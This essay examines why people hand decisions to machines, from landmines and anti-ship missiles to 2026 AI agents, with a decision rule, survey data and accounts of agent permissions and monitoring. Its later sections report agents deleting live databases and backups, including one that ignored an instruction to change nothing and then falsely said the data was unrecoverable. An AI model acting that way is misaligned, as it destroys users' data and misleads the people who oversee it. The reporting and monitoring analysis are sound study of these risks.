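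Campaigners won the ban by publicising the injuries that mines caused civilians long after wars had ended, which governments had previously been able to ignore. The International Committee of the Red Cross also published a study in 1996 in which military officers judged that mines had brought limited benefits in past wars. More than 160 countries joined the ban. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean border and never joined, and neither did Russia, China or either of the Koreas.

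Five of them, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving, and their withdrawals took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, though Lithuania and Poland border only its Kaliningrad region. Their governments said that the threat from Russia, which uses mines heavily in Ukraine, had changed since they joined. Ukraine also moved to leave, but under the treaty a country at war can't complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends.

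Opponents replied that mines do little to stop a modern army and go on harming civilians. In 2023, mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 5,757 people worldwide, and 84 per cent of those whose status was known were civilians. The withdrawing governments did not dispute the harm to civilians, but they had come to fear an invasion more, much as naval captains leave automatic defences on when they expect an attack. Finland has about 1,340 kilometres of border with Russia and 5.6 million people, so needing fewer soldiers matters more to it than to most countries.

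### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In the 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that could search for ships by itself. It flew towards the area where the crew expected the target to be, then weaved across the sea. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page, explains that the missile listened for enemy radar signals and used its own radar to lock onto a ship.

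The missile had to search for its target because the target could move a long way during the flight and the crew could not correct the missile's course after launch. The missile had a range of about 450 kilometres and flew at about 880 kilometres an hour, so a shot at full range took about half an hour. A ship sailing at 30 knots covers 28 kilometres in that time and could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres.

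Whether this counts as full autonomy is debatable. An officer normally fired at a particular warship or group, which suggests a semi-autonomous weapon. But the missile could lock onto a different ship if it found that one instead, and in a busy shipping lane that ship might well be a merchant vessel.

The Navy never fired this version in combat and had withdrawn it by the mid-1990s. One well-documented reason is the end of the Cold War, after which the Soviet fleet the missile was built to attack no longer posed much of a threat. Tomahawks had also proved useful against targets on land, and the Navy converted many of the anti-ship missiles to that role. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre adds that officers were reluctant to fire an expensive missile when they weren't sure it would find the right ship. It is hard to tell how much this reluctance contributed to the withdrawal, so the case is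 weaker evidence than it first appears. It does show that an armed force can have a weapon that searches for targets and still hesitate to use it.

The ability returned with LRASM, a newer American missile that entered service in 2018 and can find its way to a ship using its own sensors. The Pentagon treats it as semi-autonomous because people select the target.

Israel's Harpy also searches for targets by itself, yet it stayed in service, perhaps because few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar. By contrast, a merchant ship can look like a warship on a missile's radar.

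### Sentry guns on the Korean border

The SGR-A1 is a machine gun with cameras that South Korea developed in the 2000s to guard its border with the North. Sources disagree on whether it can fire on its own. Human Rights Watch (2012) calls it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon and says it can detect people and will fire if a human gives the command. Velez-Green, of the Center for a New American Security, says it can identify and destroy targets autonomously. In 2010 a spokesman for the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, denied that it could fire automatically.

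The first two accounts can both be true if the gun had an automatic mode that South Korea didn't allow its troops to use. The spokesman's denial contradicts this, unless he was describing only the version in service. Either way, nobody has shown that the gun ever fired at a person without approval.

The reasons are clearer for a similar gun, the Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DoDAAM. One of its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, and that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared it would make a mistake. The company added a step requiring a person to approve the shot.

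An army that guards a border with fixed guns loses little by keeping a person in the decision to fire. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second takes 22 minutes to cover 2 kilometres, which gives the operator time to decide, and a cable connects the operator to the gun, so jamming is not a threat. A mistake could be very serious, because the person approaching might be a defector or a soldier trying to surrender, and a wrongful killing on the border could start a larger clash. Velez-Green argues that such guns may nevertheless make war less likely there.

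The same border also has more than a million mines, by common estimates. A person who walks into the minefield may die without anyone deciding it. A person who walks towards the gun must first appear on an operator's screen. The target and the danger are the same, and the main difference is how much it costs to have a person decide. The gun reportedly costs about $200,000 and already has cameras, so adding an operator is fairly cheap, and one operator can watch several guns. Putting a camera and an operator behind every $3 mine would defeat the purpose of using mines.

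### Counterexamples to all four drivers

None of the four drivers is sufficient or necessary, though some of the counterexamples come from functions discussed earlier.

| Driver | Why it is not sufficient | Why it is not necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | People kept the decision to launch nuclear weapons, with only minutes to make it | Armies delegated killing to mines, with no deadline |
| Perceived non-lethality | Clerks still sign for refunds, which can't kill anyone | Everyone knows that mines kill |
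| Reversibility | Firms can usually recover a wrongly paid refund, but many still require a signature | Nobody can undo a mine explosion |
| Accountability gap | A person still approves the sentry gun's shots, although the victims would have little chance in court | The maker of an automated eye test accepted liability for its errors |

The need for speed doesn't seem to be enough to get a decision handed to machines, but the evidence for this is the most open to challenge, because a president with 15 minutes can still decide. However, a missile from a nearby submarine may leave no time at all, and leaders responded to that threat by protecting their ability to retaliate later, so they could wait.

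The sentry gun is also uncertain evidence about accountability. A mistaken killing on the border could have diplomatic and military consequences for South Korea even if no court ever heard the case, and those consequences may be reason enough to keep an operator.

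## Weighing the drivers against each other

Every driver has counterexamples, so none settles a case alone, but one may make up for the lack of another. A naval gun kills and its fire can't be undone, which counts against handing it to a machine, but a crew that waits too long to fire may die. A single rule shows when such a trade-off favours the machine.

### One rule for four drivers

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a way to calculate whether a person or a machine should detect failures in a system. Their criterion weighs how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and what right and wrong decisions cost. The rule below is a simplification in the same spirit, with terms added for reversibility and accountability. A decision-maker delegates when

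q·λ·D > (1 − q)·Δf·H·(1 − u)·w

The terms are:

- q: the share of alerts that are real
- λ: the share of real alerts that a person would answer too late
- D: the loss from being late
- Δf: the machine's false-action rate minus the person's
- H: the harm the decision-maker expects from one false action
- u: the share of that harm that someone can undo
- w: how far the decision-maker answers for the rest, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully)

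The left side is the average loss per alert from waiting for a person. The right side is the average extra harm per alert from using the machine, as the decision-maker feels it. Speed enters the rule as λ, perceived non-lethality as H, reversibility as u and accountability as w. The rule assumes that the machine is never late and never misses a real threat.

Suppose that being late does 1,000 units of harm and a false action does 10. A person would be late for 90 per cent of real alerts, and for every 100 harmless alerts, the machine would wrongly act on one more than a person would. Suppose also that nobody can undo the harm and that the decision-maker answers for all of it. The rule becomes 900q > 0.1(1 − q), so delegation is worthwhile when more than about one alert in 9,000 is real. The table applies these numbers to 100,000 alerts.

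| | War: 1 alert in 1,000 is real | Peace: 1 alert in 100,000 is real |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 100 | 1 |
| Expected loss from late answers if a person decides | 90,000 | 900 |
| Extra harm from false actions if the machine decides | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Better choice | Machine | Person |

As with Patriot, war and peace differ here only in the number of real attacks, which is enough to explain why a captain might leave a gun on automatic in war but not in peace. The numbers are invented, and a real captain has to guess q, as the Israeli navy did with the Hanit when it assumed nobody would fire a missile.

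The threshold of one in 9,000 is far below the 5 and 84 per cent given earlier for a ship's gun. Those were for deciding whether to fire on a single contact, while this one is for deciding who judges a long series of alerts. The machine correctly ignores most of the harmless alerts.

If someone could undo nine-tenths of the harm (u = 0.9), one real alert in 90,000 would be enough. The threshold falls just as far if the decision-maker answers for only a tenth of the harm (w = 0.1). Both changes benefit the decision-maker equally, but only the first reduces the harm to victims. An institution's eagerness to delegate therefore doesn't show whether its mistakes do little lasting harm or whether other people bear that harm.

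The weight w can also rise above 1. A commander who would lose their career for shooting down a friendly aircraft, but not for missing a missile, might give a false action ten times the weight, which moves the threshold to one in 900. The Pentagon's counter-drone memo pushes w down by making officials record the "risk of inaction".

A very large H can outweigh any need for speed. The earlier figures for a nuclear launch were 1 million lives lost by acting late and 100 million lost by a mistake. With those figures, and the other terms as in the first example, delegation would be worthwhile only if more than half of all alerts were real, and no alert so far has been.

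### Rival explanations

The rule fails badly when there is no hurry, because it ignores the labour a machine saves. If a person would never be late, λ is zero and so is the left side, so under the rule a machine that makes more mistakes than a person should never be given the task. Yet Michigan automated its fraud findings and armies laid mines, and both saved a great deal of labour.

Cost is therefore the rival explanation that most needs a place in the rule. Adding the saving per decision, s, to the left side gives

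q·λ·D + s > (1 − q)·Δf·H·(1 − u)·w

Without time pressure, this is the cost argument again. A shortage of staff works the same way, as with the automated eye test.

Recent models of AI agents also start from the cost of human work. In *Act or Escalate* (2026), an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a human check to the cost of an error. If an error costs ten times as much as a check, the agent needs to be 90 per cent sure, but if it costs only twice as much, 50 per cent is enough. *When Should a Human Take Back Control* (2026) simulates a system whose incidents come in bursts. When the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 units, people spent less time in control and incidents rose by almost a quarter. These results are calculations, not observations of real institutions, but they show how expensive supervision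 can lead to more incidents even when everyone chooses sensibly.

Cost doesn't explain the ship's gun, since the crew is aboard anyway.

People may automate some functions first because the results are easy to check. The refund example rules out ease of building as the reason. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists ease of checking among the features of a task that matter for delegation, since an easy and reliable check on the result reduces the need to trust whoever did the work.

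*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) turns a similar idea into a rule for security software. It limits how much autonomy a program may have based on five properties: how bad a mistake would be, how quickly someone can undo it, how little time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can influence the machine's inputs. A program could sort alerts without supervision and temporarily block a suspicious source under supervision, but it would need approval to change code that handles passwords. The paper treats reversibility as the most important of the five.

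That advice is sensible, but institutions have not followed it. They have used mines, which explode without any check, and Michigan kept a system whose findings were mostly wrong. The paper also requires a named person to answer for the results at every level of autonomy. Part of the system's appeal to Michigan's agency was that for years hardly anyone had to answer for its results.

The absence of bystanders, CNA's main reason for starting at sea, explains much about where navies use automatic guns. But the rule already accounts for it, because fewer harmless aircraft nearby mean a higher q, and fewer passengers in them mean a lower H. It also doesn't explain the use of mines near villages or jamming that reaches airliners.

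The evidence for rivalry as a driver is stronger. CNA expects American forces to face autonomous swarms even if a treaty restricts them, because some states won't join and armed groups will get the technology too. It warns that declining to explore such weapons would put American military dominance at risk. Rivalry also appears to increase public support. In a poll cited by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) in *Adopting AI*, 30 per cent of Americans supported developing AI for war, rising to 45 per cent if adversaries were doing so.

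In the rule, rivals raise both λ and D because they determine how soon it is too late to act, as in share trading. But Michigan's agency automated without a rival, and the Cold War rivals kept people in charge of launching nuclear weapons.

Familiarity is harder to separate from its effects, because people become familiar with a machine by using it. In their 2020 survey, Horowitz and colleagues found that 42 per cent of Americans who had never used a ride-sharing app supported self-driving cars, compared with 62 to 67 per cent of those who had. People who already let a stranger drive them may find it easier to let a computer do so, although they may also just like new technology. By the same reasoning, the researchers expected more support for robotic surgery than for self-driving cars, since almost nobody operates on themselves, but they found no such difference. Familiarity also can't explain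 the first use of anything, and Patriot lost authority after two shootdowns despite about 20 years of service.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The rule works with averages, so it treats a hundred errors at different times the same as a hundred simultaneous ones, like those caused by CrowdStrike's faulty file. A hundred hospitals that each lose a system in a different week can send patients to their neighbours, but they can't if they all lose it on the same morning.

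*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for errors that spread. If a is the share of actions nobody reviews, c the cost of a review and h the expected harm of one unreviewed action, the average cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where β measures how far errors travel through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the best policy is all or nothing: review everything when h is greater than c, and otherwise review nothing. When errors spread, a mixture can be best. In the paper's example, people should leave 78 per cent of actions unreviewed if the harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8 per cent if it is four-fifths. The formula is conceptual and nobody has fitted it to data.

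Adding a second machine to check the first helps less than it seems to if both make the same mistakes. Suppose a program errs once in 100 actions and a checking program misses one error in ten. If their failures are independent, one action in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If they coincide five times as often as they would by chance, one in 200 does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that buyers should measure this overlap instead of assuming that products from two vendors fail independently.

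Opponents create another difficulty, because they can change q and Δf once they know how the machine decides. An enemy could send cheap decoys to empty a ship's gun. This may also help explain why refunds need a signature. The rule suggests automating small refunds, since the possible harm is low and mostly recoverable. But if customers learn that a program pays every claim with a plausible receipt, some will start faking receipts.

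D and H must also be in the same unit, and often they have no common unit. A government can compare sailors' lives with airline passengers' lives, though it may value foreigners less than its own people. It is much harder to compare the salaries an agency saves with the home a wrongly accused person loses, so anyone who wants a particular answer can choose values that produce it.

Even with agreed values, the rule would predict more delegation than occurs in some settings. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* notes that in most studies of alarm systems, people do more of the task by hand than the machine's accuracy warrants.

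Finally, some people think a machine should never decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. They often describe this as a matter of human dignity. No finite value of H can represent this objection, because it doesn't depend on how often the machine is wrong.

### What surveys and experiments find

Surveys can show how widely people hold that view and what else affects their support. Horowitz and colleagues asked representative samples of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and 2020 about four autonomous technologies. The table gives average support on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2.5 is neutral.

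| Technology | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Cars | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Weapons came last both times, as perceived lethality would predict. In 2020, support for using them rose to 2.31 when the question specified a mission highly important to national security. But the four technologies differ in many ways besides lethality, and the researchers did not vary those features separately.

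Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, came closer to separating lethality from autonomy. In January 2026 they asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. Support was lower for lethal uses in every country, and lowest for a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system's average still fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89.

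Autonomous but non-lethal drones that disrupt enemy communications received much more support than the fully autonomous lethal system. The wording may have contributed to this gap, since only the lethal item mentioned the absence of a human. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were less supportive of the lethal system, but hardly differed from others in their support for military AI overall.

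A randomised experiment gives better evidence about causes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion*, asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a strike on suspected insurgents in a Nigerian village. Only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone when given no information about errors. Telling people that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds of choosing it, and telling them that the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to do so multiplied the odds by another ten. These ratios imply that support rose from 7 per cent to about 13 per cent, and then to about 60 per cent. A larger advantage in accuracy added little.

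Telling respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference to their support, although most people in a separate survey thought accountability would be harder with an autonomous drone. Concern for dignity was associated with lower support, but it mattered less when the autonomous drone was the more accurate option. In terms of the rule, Δf had a large effect on opinion, while w had almost none.

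Support for autonomous weapons also depends on their purpose. In a 2015 American experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), support was 61 per cent when the weapons protected soldiers and outperformed the alternatives, and 41 per cent when they were offensive and no more effective.

PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI* reports a 2022 survey in which 1,008 Americans judged combinations of features for armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. They preferred systems in which people and machines share control, and they often supported technologies they said they didn't trust.

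These respondents don't decide what a navy or a welfare agency automates, and people who would have to answer for an error may weigh w more heavily than the public does. Future American commanders also seem cautious. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports an experiment in which their willingness to work with AI depended on how the system performed, what it was for and who oversaw it.

### The cases compared

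The table sets eleven functions against the four drivers and the saving in labour. Several entries are judgment calls.

| Function | Person too late or absent? | Seen as non-lethal? | Reversible? | Accountability gap? | Saves much labour? | Delegated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Yes, supervised |
| Patriot | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes, until 2003 |
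| Radar jamming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Security updates | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Share trading | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit fraud findings | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the scandals |
| Automated eye test | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Landmines | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, though most countries later banned them |
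| Border sentry gun | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Small refunds | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Often not |
| Nuclear launch | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |

A driver fits a case if it is present where people delegated or absent where they didn't. If "partly" counts as yes, then speed, perceived non-lethality, accountability gaps and labour savings each fit seven of the eleven cases, and reversibility fits six. All five do worse than guessing that people always delegate, which is right in eight cases.

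Two conditions together explain the cases better. People delegate when a human decision-maker would be late, absent or expensive, and when they expect a false action to have little consequence for themselves. The second condition can hold because the action seems harmless, someone can undo it, few bystanders are near, or somebody else will bear the consequences. This explanation fits every case except small refunds, where fraud may be the reason for the signature. Nuclear launch partly meets the first condition but clearly fails the second, and the sentry gun fails both.

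Two conditions this broad could be made to fit many sets of cases, so fitting ten out of eleven is weak support. Functions whose status changed are better evidence, because the machine stayed the same. The Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire although missiles were as fast as ever, and Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings although they still saved labour. In both cases, the errors had become more damaging to the people in charge.

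## What AI agents are allowed to do alone so far

The Air Force and Michigan took authority back from their machines, but AI agents have mostly gained authority in 2026. Companies and regulators allow them much more freedom in some fields than in others.

An AI agent has unsupervised authority when it can use its tools without a person approving each step, within limits that someone set beforehand. In Anthropic's example, the owner of an agent that files business trip receipts might let it read the photographs and fill in the forms alone, but have it flag any expense over $100 or wait for confirmation before submitting anything. Users of Anthropic's apps can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so an agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before inviting anyone to a meeting.

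Changing one setting can often move an agent from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised. If the user then leaves it unattended overnight, it may be fully autonomous.

### Anthropic's study of its own customers

The most detailed figures on how much freedom people give agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The paper uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's model Claude. It also covers whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent for programmers. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the records, so they had Claude classify them.

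At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work. But they may also have interrupted more because they set harder tasks, which need more correction.

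The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This growth was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so the agent's technical ability was probably not the only cause. Users also seem to have become more willing to let it work alone.

Across the customers' agents, 80 per cent of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent), partly because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds.

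In the study, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Longer tasks are more likely to include one. If irreversible actions occurred at random, a task of 50 actions would have a 33 per cent chance of including at least one, and a task of 200 actions would have an 80 per cent chance. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer tasks would include one.

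The low share of irreversible actions also reflects the kind of work the agents were doing. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can test code before using it and usually keep earlier versions, so they can undo many mistakes. The same agent might take irreversible actions more often in a law office or a hospital.

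The study covers one company's customers over a few months, and agents built on other models may work differently. Its sample consists of isolated actions, which makes it hard to tell real work from tests. Some of the riskiest actions looked like security exercises, and the researchers could not tell whether apparent cryptocurrency trades had happened. Claude sometimes misidentified actions as having human involvement, so 73 per cent may be too high. But a customer's staff may have checked some results later, where Anthropic could not see it. The study also didn't measure how often the agents' actions caused harm.

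### Later figures and automatic checks

*How are AI Agents used?*, an independent study by the British government's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that let an agent act, such as by running code or controlling a browser, rose from 24 to 65 per cent of monthly downloads. Earlier, most downloaded tools only let an agent read or analyse information. Software and IT accounted for 90 per cent of downloads, which supports Anthropic's finding that agents mostly do technical work. But someone who downloads a tool may still require an agent to ask before using it, so downloads are better evidence of what agents can do than of what they are allowed to do alone.

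Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Research by outsiders is scarcer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how software developers supervise agents, notes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

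People approve nearly all the permission requests they receive, so a supervisor's attention can run out, as time does in air defence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than it has under the official policy. It recommends checking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. A firm can also insert a wrong proposal, with the action blocked, to see whether anyone notices.

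Anthropic has since given much of the checking to software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans began using automatic checks in August unless users or administrators had chosen otherwise. A program called a classifier sorts each action as safe or risky and blocks those that look irreversible or destructive or that reach outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent must ask a person again. In October the company announced that most of its other apps would adopt the same default.

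In a trial that Anthropic commissioned, a classifier blocked 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers caught 14 per cent. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if something was deleted, so programmers guarding their own data might do better. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Service, purchases, medicine and insurance

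Outside software, the limits on agents depend more on the field. The table gives typical arrangements for customer service and purchases, and specific examples from other fields.

| Area | What the machine may do alone | Where a person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answer questions, look up orders, often pay small refunds | Larger sums, disputes, customers who ask for a person |
| Purchases | Find and compare products; sometimes buy within a price limit | Confirms the order, or sets the limit beforehand |
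| Prescription renewals, Utah pilot | Renew common drugs that a patient already takes | New prescriptions, excluded drugs and doubtful cases |
| Health insurance, California | Approve a treatment | A clinician must make any refusal on medical grounds |
| Driverless taxis | Drive passengers on permitted roads | Remote staff answer the car's questions; regulators decide where it may drive |
| AI research at Anthropic | Do most of a task from a general instruction | Sets the goal and supervises |

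Companies mostly set their own limits on AI agents in **customer service**. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, including refunds and returns. A year later it began hiring people for this work again, after its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but made it easier for customers to reach a person. A company may be liable for what its chatbot promises, so it has a reason to limit what an agent can offer even when it lets the agent talk freely.

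A customer can let an AI agent buy something by approving either the order itself or the conditions for it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules announced in September 2025, allows both. A customer who is present signs for the exact goods and price. A customer who will be absent can sign an instruction in advance, such as to buy a certain jacket if it falls below $100 by Friday, and the agent can then complete the purchase alone. A captain's rules for an automatic gun also set conditions in advance, but a purchase can sometimes be reversed by returning the goods.

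UK AISI counted 46 published servers (packages of tools for agents) that could execute payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Many handled cryptocurrency, where no bank can reverse a payment sent to the wrong address. Stockbrokers' agents usually have a cap on the money they can use, and a cap would also protect people who use these payment tools.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI **renews prescriptions**. The AI asks patients about their health and the drugs they take, then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers them to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers prone to abuse, medicines for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can renew drugs in that class on its own.

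If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent, or about one in 80. Renewals are less risky than new prescriptions because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has taken it before. But a drug that was safe last year may not be safe after a pregnancy or a kidney problem, and the system depends on the patient to mention such changes.

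Health insurers often require a doctor to get approval before they will pay for a treatment. Software can approve a routine request within seconds. But under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified clinician may refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The law requires a person to make these decisions because a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

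The clinician's role can still become nominal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process was a simple check for matching diagnosis codes, done after treatment, that helped doctors get paid faster. Even so, a signature made in about a second is poor evidence that a doctor has judged the case.

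### Driverless taxis and California's freeway ban

A driverless taxi has more control over people's physical safety than most AI agents do. Nobody in the car can take over, and Waymo, the largest American operator, doesn't have staff steer its cars remotely in traffic. When a car's software requests help with how to proceed, remote staff can answer or suggest a route, but the software determines whether to follow the suggestion. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, so they do not watch each one.

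Remote supervision would often be too slow. At 105 kilometres an hour, a car travels 29 metres a second. A worker who needed ten seconds to understand the scene would respond only after the car had gone 290 metres.

Regulators therefore exercise much of their control by deciding where the cars may drive. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the construction incident to 5 November.

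Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zone. The DMV acted because cars had kept entering such zones despite earlier fixes and restrictions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in the state over safety problems. This time Waymo also stopped them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The cars kept running on city streets.

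In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles that Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that average is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a closed freeway lane, where a mistake can put road workers in the path of fast traffic. The DMV could act on that one weakness without taking the cars off every road. It also didn't wait for a death, unlike the Air Force with Patriot.

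### AI research under human supervision

AI companies have begun to delegate part of their own research to AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude does most of the work while a person gives a general instruction and supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

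The method leaves room for error because Anthropic's model, Claude, judged its own share of the work, using records the public can't see. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI did them, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

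Anthropic runs too many AI agents for people to supervise closely. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering there at the same time in August, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*. A monitoring program checks actions before they happen. It blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. Other software examines finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. Only the 50 or so most serious, about one in 2,000, go to a person.

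These figures don't show whether the monitoring is good enough, because a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses it when they do. People at Anthropic still choose what to work on and can stop the agents, so the arrangement is operator-supervised, but they depend on software to flag what they should check.

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of help from AI. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate concerns the pace of progress and doesn't confirm the 26 per cent, but it suggests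 that a company would lose a good deal of speed if it went back to approving every step.

### Deleted data and what people recovered

Agents with broad permissions have done serious damage without any attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a security company that sells protection against this kind of harm, collects 188 such cases. The count gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble in the same period. Individual cases better show which damage people could undo.

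In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the investor Jason Lemkin had told it to change nothing. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically, which limits what an agent can destroy during development.

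A year later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. This time backups restored only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a television show's production server reportedly erased a finished season, the backup failed, and the team had to edit the show again.

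Agents can also interrupt a service without losing data. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage the previous December by deleting and rebuilding part of a system that customers used to track their cloud costs. Amazon confirmed a brief disruption to that one service in part of China, but blamed an employee's overly broad access rights and said any tool could have caused the same problem. If Amazon is right, part of the mistake was granting too much access before the agent did anything.

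Speed limits what a supervisor can do in these cases. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a blog post from that November, says the agent deleted the backups too. A person watching the screen would have had little chance to stop the deletion. An access key that could not delete live data would have prevented it, and backups the agent could not access would have made the data much easier to restore.

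## What order of delegation the pattern predicts for AI agents

People have so far given AI agents the most freedom in software, where mistakes are usually reversible, and the least in decisions that could kill someone. The older cases would have led us to expect this. How well those cases predict what people will hand over next depends on how closely AI agents resemble the earlier machines, such as ships' guns and trading programs.

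### The argument from past cases

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have handed functions to machines when a human decision-maker would be late, absent or expensive, and when they expected a wrong action to cost them little.
2. Those who set permissions for AI agents weigh the same two things.
3. The tasks that agents could do differ widely in both.
4. So people will delegate the tasks that meet both conditions easily first, and those where a mistake would cost them most last.

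The first premise fits nearly all the functions compared so far, but it is broad enough to fit many others too.

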